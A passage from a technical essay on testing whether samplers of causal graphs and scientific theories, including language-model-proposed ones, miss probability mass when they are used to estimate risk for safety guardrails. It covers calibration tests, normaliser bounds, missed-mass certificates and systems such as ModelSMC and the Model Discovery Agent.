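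Dalrymple's reason, given in November, was that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so specialised systems for the programme were less worth funding and tools were needed sooner. Ammann adds a political judgement, that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Neither reason is a concession to the critics. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, with guarantees relative to a formal model.

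Cybersecurity comes first, partly because there is evidence that verification works there. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. For the sciences, where causes are often uncertain, Ammann suggests that we may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic could still leave out one of the ways the disease spreads.

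## Can the sampler's coverage be tested?

With only three valve graphs, you can test a sampler by scoring each one and comparing the scores with how often the sampler draws it. With twenty variables, there are far too many graphs to score, and checks that use only the sampler's own draws, such as the effective sample size, can't detect graphs it never draws. A useful test needs information from another source, such as simulated data, a trusted second sampler, or a proof that covers theories nobody has examined.

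### Simulated data with known answers

A tester can choose a graph, generate artificial data from it, and see whether the sampler finds it. Researchers often score the sampler by the average number of edges they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one.

This measure can favour a collapsed sampler over a correct one. Suppose the posterior probabilities of the valve graphs are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and each graph is true with that frequency. Any two of the graphs differ by one change. A correct sampler's draw matches the truth with probability 1/81 + 16/81 + 16/81, or 41%, so it is off by 0.59 changes on average. A sampler that always draws S→V is right 4/9 of the time, so it is off by 0.56 changes on average. *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) discusses how to judge such samplers fairly.

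Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose a better way to use simulated data. Applied to graphs, it has four steps:

1. Draw a graph from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that graph.
3. Have the sampler draw, say, nine graphs for those data.
4. Compute some number for all ten graphs, such as how many edges each has, and record where the true graph ranks.

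If the sampler is correct, the true graph is another draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The tester repeats the steps many times and plots how often each rank occurs. If the true graph ranks first or last too often, the sampler's draws are typically too similar, and if it ranks in the middle too often, they are too spread out.

Many graphs have the same number of edges, so ties are common. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) break such ties at random in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*.

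Suppose the three valve graphs have equal priors and the sampler never draws V→S, whatever the data. Let the number be 1 for V→S and 0 for the other two. In a third of the simulations V→S is the true graph, and it always ranks highest because all nine draws get 0. In the other simulations, all ten graphs tie, so the true one ranks highest one time in ten. Overall, the true graph ranks highest 40% of the time instead of 10%, which would be obvious after a hundred simulations.

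A well-known weakness of the test is that a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior will pass if the number depends only on the graph. The true graph also came from the prior, so it again looks like another draw. Modrák and colleagues show that the test can detect such a sampler if the number also depends on the data, which many researchers had believed was impossible. They recommend using the likelihood, because the true theory usually fits its own data better than a theory drawn blindly from the prior and so ranks high too often.

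In a test on a simple problem with two unknown averages, checking the likelihood took only a handful of simulations to detect a sampler that ignored all the data. When the sampler ignored one of three data points, reliable detection took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the likelihood of all the data gave little sign of the problem even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed it fairly quickly.

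The likelihood isn't always the best quantity to test. Some scoring formulas give V→S and S→V the same likelihood for every record, so if the two graphs also have equal priors, a sampler that draws S→V wherever it should have drawn V→S would pass a test based on the likelihood.

Modrák and colleagues prove that ranking theories by one particular number exposes any incorrect sampler, given enough simulations. The number is the correct posterior probability of a theory divided by the probability that the sampler gives it. They call this impractical because it requires the correct posterior. However, they also prove that rescaling the numbers for a given dataset makes no difference, since the ranks stay the same. Dividing the theory's score by the sampler's probability is therefore enough, and this gives the importance weight from the effective sample size test.

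If V→S is the true graph and the collapsed sampler never draws it, that graph's weight is infinite, so it ranks highest every time. The tester doesn't need to suspect V→S in advance. The weights reveal the collapse here because the simulation supplies a graph that the sampler didn't choose. Weights computed only from the sampler's own draws would miss it. For large graphs, the sampler's probability of drawing a given graph is hard to compute, because it is a sum over all the ways the sampler could build that graph.

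A related test, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), needs only the sampler's draws, not probabilities (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023, *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*). Suppose the unknown is a position on a map. The tester picks a random reference point and finds what fraction of the sampler's draws are closer to it than the true position is. Over many simulations with a correct sampler, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

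In one experiment, the unknown was a 256-pixel image of a galaxy, distorted by the gravity of another galaxy. Lemos and colleagues needed only 500 simulations, with 1,000 draws each, to distinguish an exact sampler from a biased one. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) also uses TARP to compare several samplers by how far their results are from the ideal.

Lemos and colleagues prove that a sampler is correct if it passes their test for every way of choosing the reference points, including ways that depend on the data. If the points don't depend on the data, a sampler that returns the prior can pass, as it did in one of their experiments. Their proof also assumes that the unknowns vary continuously and that the sampler gives some probability to everything the posterior does. A collapsed sampler of causal graphs satisfies neither assumption. A tester could still measure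 the distance between graphs by counting edge changes, but the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Overconfident neural networks

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested seven methods for estimating posteriors, five of which rely on neural networks. They used simulated data from seven problems, including the spread of an infection and the masses of two colliding black holes. The unknowns were a few numerical parameters, not graphs. If a method is correct, the regions to which it gives 95% probability should contain the true values in 95% of the simulated cases. If the regions contain the true values less often, the method is overconfident.

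Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Hermans and colleagues gave the methods between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but having many didn't guarantee it would disappear. The problems had at most three unknowns, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results on problems with more unknowns.

Some of the methods work in rounds, using their current estimate to decide what to simulate next. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an early mistake can then reinforce itself. If the method wrongly rules out some values, it stops running simulations at those values and never gets the data that would correct it. GFlowNets can lose modes in a similar way.

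Averaging five networks made the estimates less overconfident than those of a typical single network, but they were sometimes still overconfident. A tester can also widen the regions until, in simulations, they contain the truth as often as they should. Neither method would recover V→S if all five samplers gave it zero probability, because its average probability would also be zero, and even a region containing everything the samplers ever draw would exclude it.

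Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer overly cautious estimates to overconfident ones, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research and does much more harm than keeping an implausible one. They also show that an ordinary measure of accuracy can give an overconfident estimate and an underconfident one the same score. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to these experiments and argues that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior.

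This is good advice for a scientist, but an underconfident sampler doesn't always make a guardrail more cautious. A sampler that ignored the data and drew each valve graph a third of the time would estimate the risk of a dangerous spike at 11.3%, below the correct 14.4%. If the language contained 100 harmless graphs and one harmful one, all with equal priors, the same sampler would estimate the risk at about 2.3%, however strongly the data favoured the harmful graph.

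### From simulated data to the real record

Talts and colleagues stress that passing their test guarantees nothing about any single dataset. Errors on different datasets can cancel out. In one example from Modrák and colleagues, the true value ranks low too often for some datasets and high too often for others, so the overall distribution of ranks looks perfect.

The simulations also come mostly from theories that were probable before the data. For example, the timetable theory's prior is about 33,000 times lower than that of V→S, so if V→S has a prior of a third, the timetable theory would generate about one simulated record in 100,000. A run of 1,000 simulations would almost certainly include no records from the timetable theory, although that theory might score far higher than V→S on the real record.

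Many samplers, such as DAG-GFlowNet, learn the posterior for a single dataset, so the tester has to train a new network for every simulated record. Hermans and colleagues point out that such a test measures the training procedure, not the network that people will use. It also takes more computation. For their problems, testing a method that had to start again for each dataset took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 days for a method whose network could handle any dataset.

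Modrák and colleagues mention a partial solution: keep only the simulated datasets that resemble the real one. With the ten-hour valve record, the tester could keep only simulated records that have exactly the same number of hours with each combination of valve and pressure. If the three graphs have equal priors and every rate is equally likely beforehand, about one simulated record in 510 matches. From 100,000 simulations she would get about 200 matches, about 43% of them generated by V→S. The graphs that generated these matches are exact draws from the real posterior, so they would immediately expose a sampler that never drew V→S.

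This works because the record is short. With a thousand hours or twenty variables, she might never get an exact match. She could accept approximate matches, but the graphs that generated them would no longer be exact samples from the posterior.

### Bounding the normaliser from both sides

The collapsed sampler learned a normaliser of 5. Anyone who knew that the correct value is 9 could see that the sampler had found only 5/9 of the total score. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) describe a way to bracket the normaliser with two estimates, one probably too low and the other probably too high.

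The low estimate comes from annealed importance sampling. This method draws a theory from the prior and moves towards the posterior in many small steps, each increasing how much the likelihood counts. At each step it makes random changes to the theory and updates a running weight. The final weight equals the normaliser on average, but it is often far too low and occasionally very high. The chance that it is at least 10 times the normaliser is at most one in ten, and the chance that it is at least 1,000 times the normaliser is at most one in a thousand.

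The high estimate comes from running the same process in reverse, from the posterior back to the prior. The weight then equals 1/Z on average and is unlikely to be much higher than that, so its inverse is unlikely to be much lower than Z. With enough computation, the two estimates converge.

If the two estimates for the valve were 8.9 and 9.1, the collapsed sampler's value of 5 would clearly be wrong, and it would have missed about 44% of the mass. This is more informative than most tests, which at best show that something is wrong. If the estimates stay far apart, the tester knows that she needs more computation.

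However, the reverse process has to start from an exact draw from the posterior. She has one only for simulated data, where the theory that generated the data is such a draw. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper estimate without one. They explain that a lower bound only requires finding theories with high scores, whereas an upper bound requires showing that none have been missed.

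Starting from one of the collapsed sampler's draws doesn't solve the problem. A simple version of the reverse method shows why. It averages 1/likelihood over draws from the posterior and inverts the result. If each valve graph has a prior of 1/3, scores of 1, 4 and 4 mean likelihoods of 3, 12 and 12. With draws from the correct posterior, the average is

1/9 × 1/3 + 8/9 × 1/12 = 1/9,

which gives the correct normaliser, 9. With the collapsed sampler's draws, it is

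1/5 × 1/3 + 4/5 × 1/12 = 2/15,

which gives 7.5. The supposed upper estimate is then below the true value. Comparing it with other methods may not help either, because Grosse and colleagues report that very different methods sometimes agree closely on a value that is far from correct.

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, try to connect the simulated results with real data. They fit the model's general settings to the real data, simulate new data with those settings, and measure the sampler's error on the simulated data. They then check that the sampler behaves similarly on both datasets. Their error measure covers both probable theories the sampler neglects and improbable ones it draws too often. It applies directly to annealed importance sampling and a few similar methods, so a neural sampler would need a different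 way to measure the error.

The fitted settings may also carry over the sampler's mistake. If a tester simulated new plants from what the collapsed sampler inferred about the real one, the valve wouldn't cause spikes in any of them. The sampler could then do very well on the simulated data despite failing on the real data, because it leaves out theories in which the valve causes spikes.

### Tests for samplers of logical formulas

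Computer scientists have a similar problem with programs that draw random solutions to a logical formula. Ideally, such a program returns every solution equally often, but a formula can have too many solutions to list.

Suppose a formula has N solutions and a faulty sampler draws only from a random half of them. If the tester doesn't know which half, the draws look like those of a correct sampler until some solution comes up twice. Repeats become likely only after roughly √N draws, for the same reason that a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday. Any test that uses only the draws therefore needs roughly √N of them. For the roughly 10^72 graphs on twenty variables, that would be about 10^36 draws.

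A tester can do much better if she can also restrict what the sampler chooses from. Chakraborty and Meel's program Barbarik, introduced in 2019, does this. It takes one solution from the sampler under test and another from a trusted sampler, then builds a new formula that limits the choice to these two. The sampler under test should then pick each about half the time. If it is biased, its own solution is probably one it produces too often, so it will pick that one more than half the time.

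According to *On Testing of Samplers* (2020), Barbarik will, with high probability, accept a sampler that is close enough to uniform and reject one that is far from uniform. The guarantee of rejection assumes that the sampler treats the restricted formula the same way as the original. Barbarik rejected several samplers in experiments that included STS, QuickSampler and UniGen, which suggests that the assumption often holds well enough in practice. But the method couldn't easily be extended to samplers meant to draw some solutions more often than others, as a sampler of theories should.

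Later programs have filled some of the gaps. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) lists Barbarik2 for samplers with unequal weights, Barbarik3 for constrained samplers, and others for special kinds of formula. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), which uses several statistical tests together, says this kind of testing has led to better samplers, such as CMSGen, which resulted from improvements to Barbarik.

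It also identifies the main weakness of Barbarik, which is that the results are unreliable unless the reference sampler is uniform. Nobody has a trusted reference sampler for theories of the world.

Comparing two solutions is still useful, because the ratio of two explicit theories' scores can replace the trusted sampler. The tester only needs a second theory that the sampler didn't choose.

### Editing the sampled theories

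The simplest way to get another theory is to change one that the sampler has drawn. Suppose the collapsed sampler has drawn S→V 800 times in 1,000 draws. The tester reverses the arrow and finds that V→S has the same score, 4. A correct sampler would draw the two graphs equally often, so V→S should have appeared hundreds of times instead of never. With one edit, the tester has found a gap that the training loss, the effective sample size and the Good–Turing estimate did not reveal.

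This test works on the real data and needs no simulation. It also shows what is missing, so the tester can add V→S to the risk estimate and use it in further training. MC³ works similarly and found a group of protein graphs that DAG-GFlowNet had missed.

In a graph with twenty variables there are 190 pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. So at most 380 graphs are one edit away from any given graph, and a computer can score them all quickly. There are up to 72,000 graphs two edits away, 9 million three edits away, and about 4 trillion six edits away. A tester concerned about harm could start with the edits that matter most, such as adding an arrow into the variable for harm, which can be done in at most 19 ways.

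Making one edit at a time and keeping each change that raises the score can fail to reach distant theories that are good only as a whole. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and the record has ten hours with each of the four combinations of valve positions. The alarm sounds in half the hours whether the first valve is open or closed, so knowing that valve's position alone doesn't help predict the alarm. The same is true of the second valve.

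With the earlier formula for spikes, and equal priors, the graphs compare as follows.

| Arrows into the alarm | Score relative to no arrows |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| From one valve | 0.38 |
| From both valves | About 390 million |

A tester who tried single edits would see the score fall whichever arrow she added, so she would have no reason to continue, even though the graph with both arrows is hundreds of millions of times more probable. She would find it by trying every pair of edits. But if the alarm depended in the same way on six valves, adding five or fewer of the arrows wouldn't help, and she would need to add all six at once.

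A sampler that builds graphs one edge at a time can have the same difficulty, so the theories editing fails to find may often be the ones the sampler missed. If editing finds a missing theory, the sampler is certainly wrong, but if editing finds nothing, better theories may still exist farther away.

### A certificate for the missed mass

An auditor needs an upper limit on the scores of the unexamined theories to prove that little is missing. She can sometimes find one when the theories are explicit.

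Let F be the total score of the theories she has found, and let U be the total prior probability of all the others. She can calculate U without listing the others, because it is 1 minus the total prior of the theories she has found. Suppose she can also prove that no unseen theory has a likelihood above L. The unseen theories' scores then add up to at most U × L. The missed mass m is their share of the total score, so

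m ≤ UL / (UL + F).

For example, suppose the unseen theories have 40% of the prior, none has a likelihood above 0.01, and the theories found have a total score of 0.0015. Then UL is 0.004, and the missed mass is at most 0.004/0.0055, or 73%, which is valid but nearly useless as a guarantee.

If L is a single limit for every theory in the language, the result cannot be lower than U. The theories found have a total prior of 1 − U and likelihoods of at most L, so F is at most (1 − U)L, and the formula gives at least UL/(UL + (1 − U)L) = U. To certify a missed mass below 1%, the auditor would have to examine theories with more than 99% of the prior. If all the graphs on twenty variables had equal priors, scoring a trillion of them would still leave U almost exactly 1.

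The auditor can get a much better result by dividing the unseen theories into groups, or *branches*, and proving a separate limit for each. Suppose the plant's record covers 14 hours, seven of them with a spike, and the theories only have to predict the spikes. One branch contains every theory in which spikes happen at a constant rate, independently from hour to hour, whatever the valve does. If the rate is p, the likelihood is p^7 × (1 − p)^7, which is highest when p is one half, at about 0.00006. The auditor therefore knows that each of the infinitely many theories in this branch has a likelihood below 0.0001, without looking at them individually.

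Suppose this branch has a prior of 0.3, and the remaining unseen theories form a second branch with a prior of 0.1, for which she can prove a limit of 0.001.

| Unseen branch | Prior | Limit on likelihood | Limit on total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spike rate | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.4 | | 0.00013 |

The missed mass is now at most 0.00013/0.00163, or 8%, although the unseen theories still have 40% of the prior.

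If the theories found give a 2% risk, weighted by their scores, the true risk is at most about 9.8%, which assumes that harm is certain under every unseen theory. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would still block the action. But the auditor can leave the first branch out of the worst case if the valve makes no difference under any of its theories and the risk is at most 2%, because including them can't raise the average above 2%. The second branch alone allows a missed mass of 6.3% and a risk of 8.1%. If she split it into smaller branches and lowered the overall limit on its likelihood to 0.0004, the highest possible risk would be about 4.5%, and the guardrail could permit the action.

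Such a certificate is possible only because the theories are explicit. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, an auditor can bound a branch's total prior from the opening bits its theories share. In a suitable code, theories that begin with the same five bits together have at most 1/32 of the prior. She can bound their likelihoods from what they have in common, such as a constant spike rate. If the world model were an opaque network, she wouldn't know which weight settings amounted to a constant spike rate, so she couldn't group those settings together.

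The certificate also avoids the limitation that Xu proved for methods that check scores only at a finite number of points, because the formula for a branch covers everything in that branch. The certificate is valid whichever sampler supplies the theories that make up F, though a sampler with terrible coverage would probably make the bound high.

Richer languages are harder to certify. Adding latent variables or feedback loops to the valve language would create many new theories, and some of them could fit almost any record. The auditor would then have to use higher limits or divide the theories into many more branches.

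If the language allows any program, even a narrow branch probably contains one that prints the record. That program has a likelihood of 1, so L is 1 for the branch, and only its low prior keeps its score down. The unseen prior then has to be much smaller than F. V→S gives the ten-hour record, including the valve's settings, a probability of about one in 2.5 million. For a year of similar hours, the probability would be roughly 2^(−15,000), and the share of the prior that the auditor had not accounted for would have to be even smaller. She would also need to know what each program outputs, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

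In practice, such a certificate therefore needs a restricted language. Directed acyclic graphs are easier to certify than arbitrary programs, partly because they exclude feedback, but a certificate for them would not help if the real plant contained a feedback loop.

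## Does it help if the network only proposes theories and a standard algorithm weighs them?

A neural sampler has to find good theories and draw each one at the right rate. A designer can leave the rates to a standard algorithm, which scores the theories the network proposes and weights them by score. The network then only needs to propose a good theory occasionally. This corrects wrong proportions among the proposed theories, but it can't give any weight to a theory the network hasn't proposed.

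### Correcting the proportions

Importance weights, which can test a sampler, can also correct its estimates. In importance sampling, each draw of a theory h counts with its weight

w(h) = score(h) / q(h),

where q(h) is the probability that the network proposes h. The theory's estimated posterior is its share of the total weight. Take the valve sampler that draws V→S one time in ten, when it should do so four times in nine. In 1,000 draws, it would typically produce the following.

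| Graph | Score | Draws | Weight of each draw | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 1 | 180 | 5.56 | 1,000 | 1/9 |
| S→V | 4 | 720 | 5.56 | 4,000 | 4/9 |
| V→S | 4 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 4/9 |

The shares are now correct. The estimated risk of a dangerous spike rises from 4.8% to 14.4%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the action. The collapsed sampler's estimate stays at 2%, because all its draws have the same weight of 5.

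If the sampler proposes V→S once in a million draws, importance sampling is correct in theory, but almost every practical run gives the wrong answer. About 999 in every 1,000 runs of 1,000 draws never produce V→S, and their average weight, which estimates the normaliser, is 5. The remaining run typically draws V→S once, with a weight of 4 million, so its average is about 4,005. Across all the runs, the estimates average 9, which is the true normaliser. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that only the normaliser estimate is unbiased, and that the estimated distribution is biased in any finite run. If 1,000 engineers each did one run, about 999 would get a risk of 2% and one would get about 30%, when the correct risk is 14.4%.

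Markov chain Monte Carlo holds one theory at a time. When the current theory is h and the network proposes h′, the algorithm accepts the change with probability

min { 1, score(h′) q(h | h′) / ( score(h) q(h′ | h) ) },

where q(h′ | h) is the chance of proposing h′ from h. Suppose the network proposes V→S from S→V one time in 100, but proposes S→V from V→S half the time. The algorithm accepts every move to V→S and only one in 50 of the moves back, so it spends equal time on the two graphs, as it should. If the network proposed V→S once in a million steps, the long-run proportions would still be right, but a run that started at S→V would usually stay there for hundreds of thousands of steps.

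Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of weighted theories, called *particles*. It repeatedly copies those with high weights, drops those with low weights and changes some of the copies. Copying never produces a new theory, so this method also depends on the changes the network proposes.

If the program can recognise when two proposals are the same theory, it can list the distinct ones and divide each score by the total, without needing to know q(h). V→S would have to appear only once for the three graphs to get exactly 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The estimate can go wrong if the program fails to recognise duplicates. If the network wrote S→V in ten slightly different ways and the program counted each as a separate theory with a score of 4, V→S would have only 4/45 of the total. The estimated risk would be 4.5%, and the guardrail would permit the action.

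### What the guarantees assume

All these methods require the network to have a positive chance of proposing every theory with positive posterior probability. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) call this "support coverage" in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. Their system, ModelSMC, uses a language model to write and revise simulator programs, and sequential Monte Carlo to weigh them. They prove that an idealised version approaches the correct posterior as the number of particles grows without limit. The proof assumes support coverage, exact likelihoods and bounded weights.

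A language model can usually satisfy support coverage, since it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But the theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of particles, and the condition holds whether a theory has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of being proposed. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), which also weighs programs from a language model, notes that poor proposals make its method less efficient without affecting the guarantees for the exact posterior. This is true, but anyone running the method has only an approximation of that posterior.

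Both systems also take the prior from the language model, so a program that the model seldom writes counts as improbable before any data come in. In the idealised version of ModelSMC, the prior and the proposal probability cancel, leaving the likelihood as the weight. This simplifies the weighting, but it means the network does more than propose theories. If the network wrote V→S once in a million tries, and that were also the prior probability of V→S, even an exact calculation from the ten-hour record would give V→S almost no posterior probability. A sampler that never proposed V→S would then miss almost no posterior mass, because the prior had already made V→S improbable.

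Wahl and colleagues tested the weighing separately by proposing models at random, with equal probability, from a set of 20 candidates. The correct model made up about 80% of the population at its peak. They conclude that ModelSMC reliably identifies the true model once the language model has proposed it, but they acknowledge that the language model's ability to propose relevant structures is a bottleneck.

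In an experiment on kidneys, Wahl and colleagues removed the hormone mechanism from a published model of how the body regulates potassium and used ModelSMC to find a replacement. Nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of mechanisms resembling the original. The researchers take the absence of heavily weighted alternatives as a sign that the data rule out broad classes of hypotheses. The data may rule out the alternatives the language model proposed, but they can't rule out mechanisms that ModelSMC never scored. The language model's training data may also have included the original model, which dates from 2022.

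Keeping a population also did not clearly improve the search. When ModelSMC used a single particle and kept revising its latest program, its best model had a better median likelihood on all three tasks, although Wahl and colleagues consider the results comparable.

### The Model Discovery Agent

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives the division of labour one of its most thorough tests. His system learns how a simulated reaction, patient or nerve cell works from a small number of experiments. A language model proposes *structures*, such as the form of an equation, and conventional programs do all the numerical work. Each round has four steps:

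1. Fit every structure in the pool to the data and compute its weight.
2. Choose the experiment on which the weighted structures disagree most, and run it.
3. Check how well the best structure explains the results.
4. If the errors are too large, ask the language model for more structures, usually showing it where the current ones fail.

Weighing a structure requires averaging its likelihood over all the values its parameters might take. Murphy's most careful method does this with sequential Monte Carlo. It draws many parameter values from the prior, then introduces the likelihood gradually, reweighting, copying and slightly changing the values at each stage. For nerve cells, a further layer of particles tracks the cell's hidden state over time.

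The chemistry and glucose experiments use a faster approximation, BIC, which penalises each parameter. With 25 measurements, an extra parameter has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 12% to be worth including. According to Murphy's August 2026 abstract, sequential Monte Carlo also handled the structures. In the revised paper, the program instead lists the structures in the pool and normalises their weights directly.

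| Benchmark | What the agent has to learn | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | Rate laws of 57 simulated enzyme reactions | 3 given, 22 chosen | Passed 78.4% of runs |
| GlucoseBench | How 30 virtual diabetic patients respond to meals and insulin | 2 given, 4 chosen | Predicted glucose much better than all the other methods, but only tied with simpler ones on insulin |
| NeuronBench | How six simulated nerve cells respond to electric current | 2 given, 8 chosen | Predicted better than a language model that forecast the results directly |

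A ChemBench run passes if its log-scale error under new conditions is below 0.05. The main rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an equation-search program, passed 15.8% of its runs. Some of the others failed because they produced laws that the benchmark could not evaluate.

The NeuronBench comparison shows how much the calculations matter when the proposals are held fixed. Murphy gave four versions of the agent the same structures and data. The versions that allowed for random behaviour in the cell's channels did much better than those that didn't. On one cell, the error was 0.38 with this allowance and 7.41 without it.

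ChemBench also measures how much missing theories reduce performance. Murphy compared the full agent with one restricted to nine textbook laws. Both passed every run on the nine reactions that follow those laws, but on the other 48, the full agent's pass rate after 15 measurements was almost 40 percentage points higher. A language model can therefore supply many laws that a fixed list lacks, at least in a field where chemists have already written about the ingredients.

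Murphy acknowledges that its calculation "does not account for unproposed model mass", because the weights always add up to 1 over the structures in the pool. For one virtual patient, a single structure had 99.81% of the weight after six experiments. The simulator that generated the data has 13 hidden variables, while the agent's structures can have at most six. The 99.81% therefore means only that the structure did far better than the others in the pool, and can't be the probability that it is true. Setting aside some probability for unproposed structures would better reflect this uncertainty, but somebody would have to estimate the missed mass to decide how much.

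The language model can also affect the weights, because it sets the range of values each parameter may take, sometimes after seeing the data. Making one parameter's range ten times narrower around a good fit can raise the average likelihood almost tenfold, and doing this for three parameters can raise it almost a thousandfold. Murphy warns about this and suggests fixing the ranges before the results come in. He also notes that removing low-scoring structures to save computation can discard one that would have become useful later. His claims are about predicting new experiments, and he doesn't treat the weights as calibrated probabilities that a mechanism is correct.

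### When poor fit reveals a missing theory

The differences between a theory's predictions and the data are called *residuals*. If every theory in the pool has large residuals, something is probably missing, and we can detect this without a list of alternatives. This check is the main advantage of Murphy's design over a sampler that never compares its theories with new observations.

Small residuals are much weaker evidence that the pool contains the right theory. S→V fits the plant's hourly record exactly as well as V→S, so the residuals won't show that V→S is missing. A theory can also treat a real pattern as noise. If control software opens the valve on a timetable, a theory in which the valve opens at random half the time already allows for openings it can't predict, so its residuals look normal unless somebody plots them by time of day.

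One of Murphy's runs shows how a good fit can mislead. After eight measurements of a reaction, one law had over 90% of the weight and a median error of at most 5% on the data. The agent took this as a sign of success and cut its pool from 14 laws to six. But its error under new conditions fell sharply only after 15 measurements, when a new batch of proposals added a better law. For a reaction of the same type, the law it had after 15 measurements passed the test but contained three factors absent from the true law.

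Using a median is a particular problem for rare harms. Murphy chose it so that a few odd measurements would not dominate, and he acknowledges that it can delay the search for new structures after one informative failure. With 25 measurements, a theory could be badly wrong about as many as 12 without pushing the median above the threshold. A theory that failed only in the one case where the vessel ruptured would therefore pass. For a guardrail, a single large error should probably be enough to trigger a search.

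Choosing experiments well can expose some omissions. Murphy's rule looks for the action a with the largest weighted disagreement,

V(a) = Σ P(h | D) (μ_h(a) − μ̄(a))²,

where μ_h(a) is the result that theory h predicts and μ̄(a) is the weighted average prediction. Suppose the pool contains only S→V and "no edge". Both predict a 2% risk when the engineer opens the valve, so the disagreement is zero and the rule sees nothing to learn from that experiment, although it is the one that would test V→S directly.

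The two graphs do give different predictions for what happens if she raises the pressure slightly, because under S→V the valve should open more often. If V→S is true, the valve won't respond, and S→V loses its weight. That leaves "no edge", under which the link between valve and spikes in the old record is a coincidence. With a long enough record, this would be very implausible, and the agent would have reason to ask for new theories. The rule would therefore have exposed the gap indirectly, by eliminating the wrong theory that had been hiding it.

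If she instead opens the valve ten times and three dangerous spikes follow, the residuals will reveal the omission, because at a 2% risk, three or more spikes in ten openings would happen less than once in a thousand such series. But a guardrail is supposed to act before the spikes. Residuals come from what people have already done or observed, so they provide little information about an action unlike any of those.

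### WorldLLM and theories in plain English

In Murphy's system, a structure is executable, so an auditor can recompute its likelihood. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the work to language models. It learns the rules of a small text game in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed baby animals. One language model, the "Scientist", writes theories in English. Another, the "Statistician", uses a theory to assign a probability to each event in the game. A third component, the "Experimenter", plays the game to collect more events.

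The Statistician's probabilities serve as the likelihood, so a theory's score depends on how well a network applies the theory. Levy and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a small model, as both Scientist and Statistician. A true theory could score low because the model misinterpreted it, and a false one could score high because its wording happened to steer the model towards the right answers.

The weighing is also only loosely Bayesian. The system treats all theories as equally probable beforehand and accepts a new one by comparing likelihoods alone, without the factor q(h | h′)/q(h′ | h) that corrects for the Scientist proposing some changes more often than their reverses. In the earlier example, where the network proposed V→S one time in 100 and the reverse change half the time, leaving out this factor would reduce the share of time the sampler spends on V→S from a half to about 2%. WorldLLM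 also predicts from the last set of theories it accepted, instead of averaging over several sets.

Even so, the theories improved prediction in most of the experiments, and the choice of data made a large difference. In the first version of the paper, Levy and colleagues scored each way of playing on a scale where 0 means the theories gave no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. For events in which a plant grew, random play scored 0.34. An Experimenter trained to seek events that the current theories predicted badly scored 0.62, and one that collected the same mix of events as the test scored 0.81. The proposer was the same each time, so the better data evidently helped it write better theories.

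Seeking out badly predicted events is an active version of the residual check. Its known weakness is that truly random events stay hard to predict under any theory, so the Experimenter may keep returning to them and learn nothing.

A compromise is to use the language model only for likelihoods that can't be obtained another way. In *Language and Experience* (2025), theories of a video game are programs, and simulating each one shows how well it predicts what the player has seen. The language model only estimates how probable another person's written advice would be under each theory. *Language and Experience* concedes that the language model doesn't accurately represent human speakers, but argues that only relative likelihoods matter. This helps if the estimates are wrong by the same factor for every theory, but not if the error varies between theories.

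### How varied are a language model's proposals?

Many recent systems share this design. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes programs that might explain another agent's behaviour, and in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), it writes a fixed number of candidate simulators. Each system then computes probabilities over only those programs, so the range of proposals matters a great deal. But most research on how varied a model's proposals are concerns creative writing and word games, not scientific theories.

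Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put a lighthouse in half of the stories it wrote when asked 20,000 times to "write a story," according to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026). A scientific question with data attached is much more specific than that request, so the proposed theories should vary more from problem to problem, but they might still return to the same few ideas within one problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites research finding that this kind of repetition reduces exploration when models search for solutions.

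*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that models that usually repeat themselves produce novel poems when sampled often enough. For rare or unusual requests, their variety approached that of human poets. So the missing ideas may be improbable rather than absent, and asking explicitly for unusual theories may bring them out. But Murphy's chemistry agent requests at most 12 laws at the start and six at a time after that. A law with a one-in-10,000 chance per proposal has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 proposals. The paper also notes that this hidden variety is hard to demonstrate when nobody knows the full range of possible outputs, as is usual in science.

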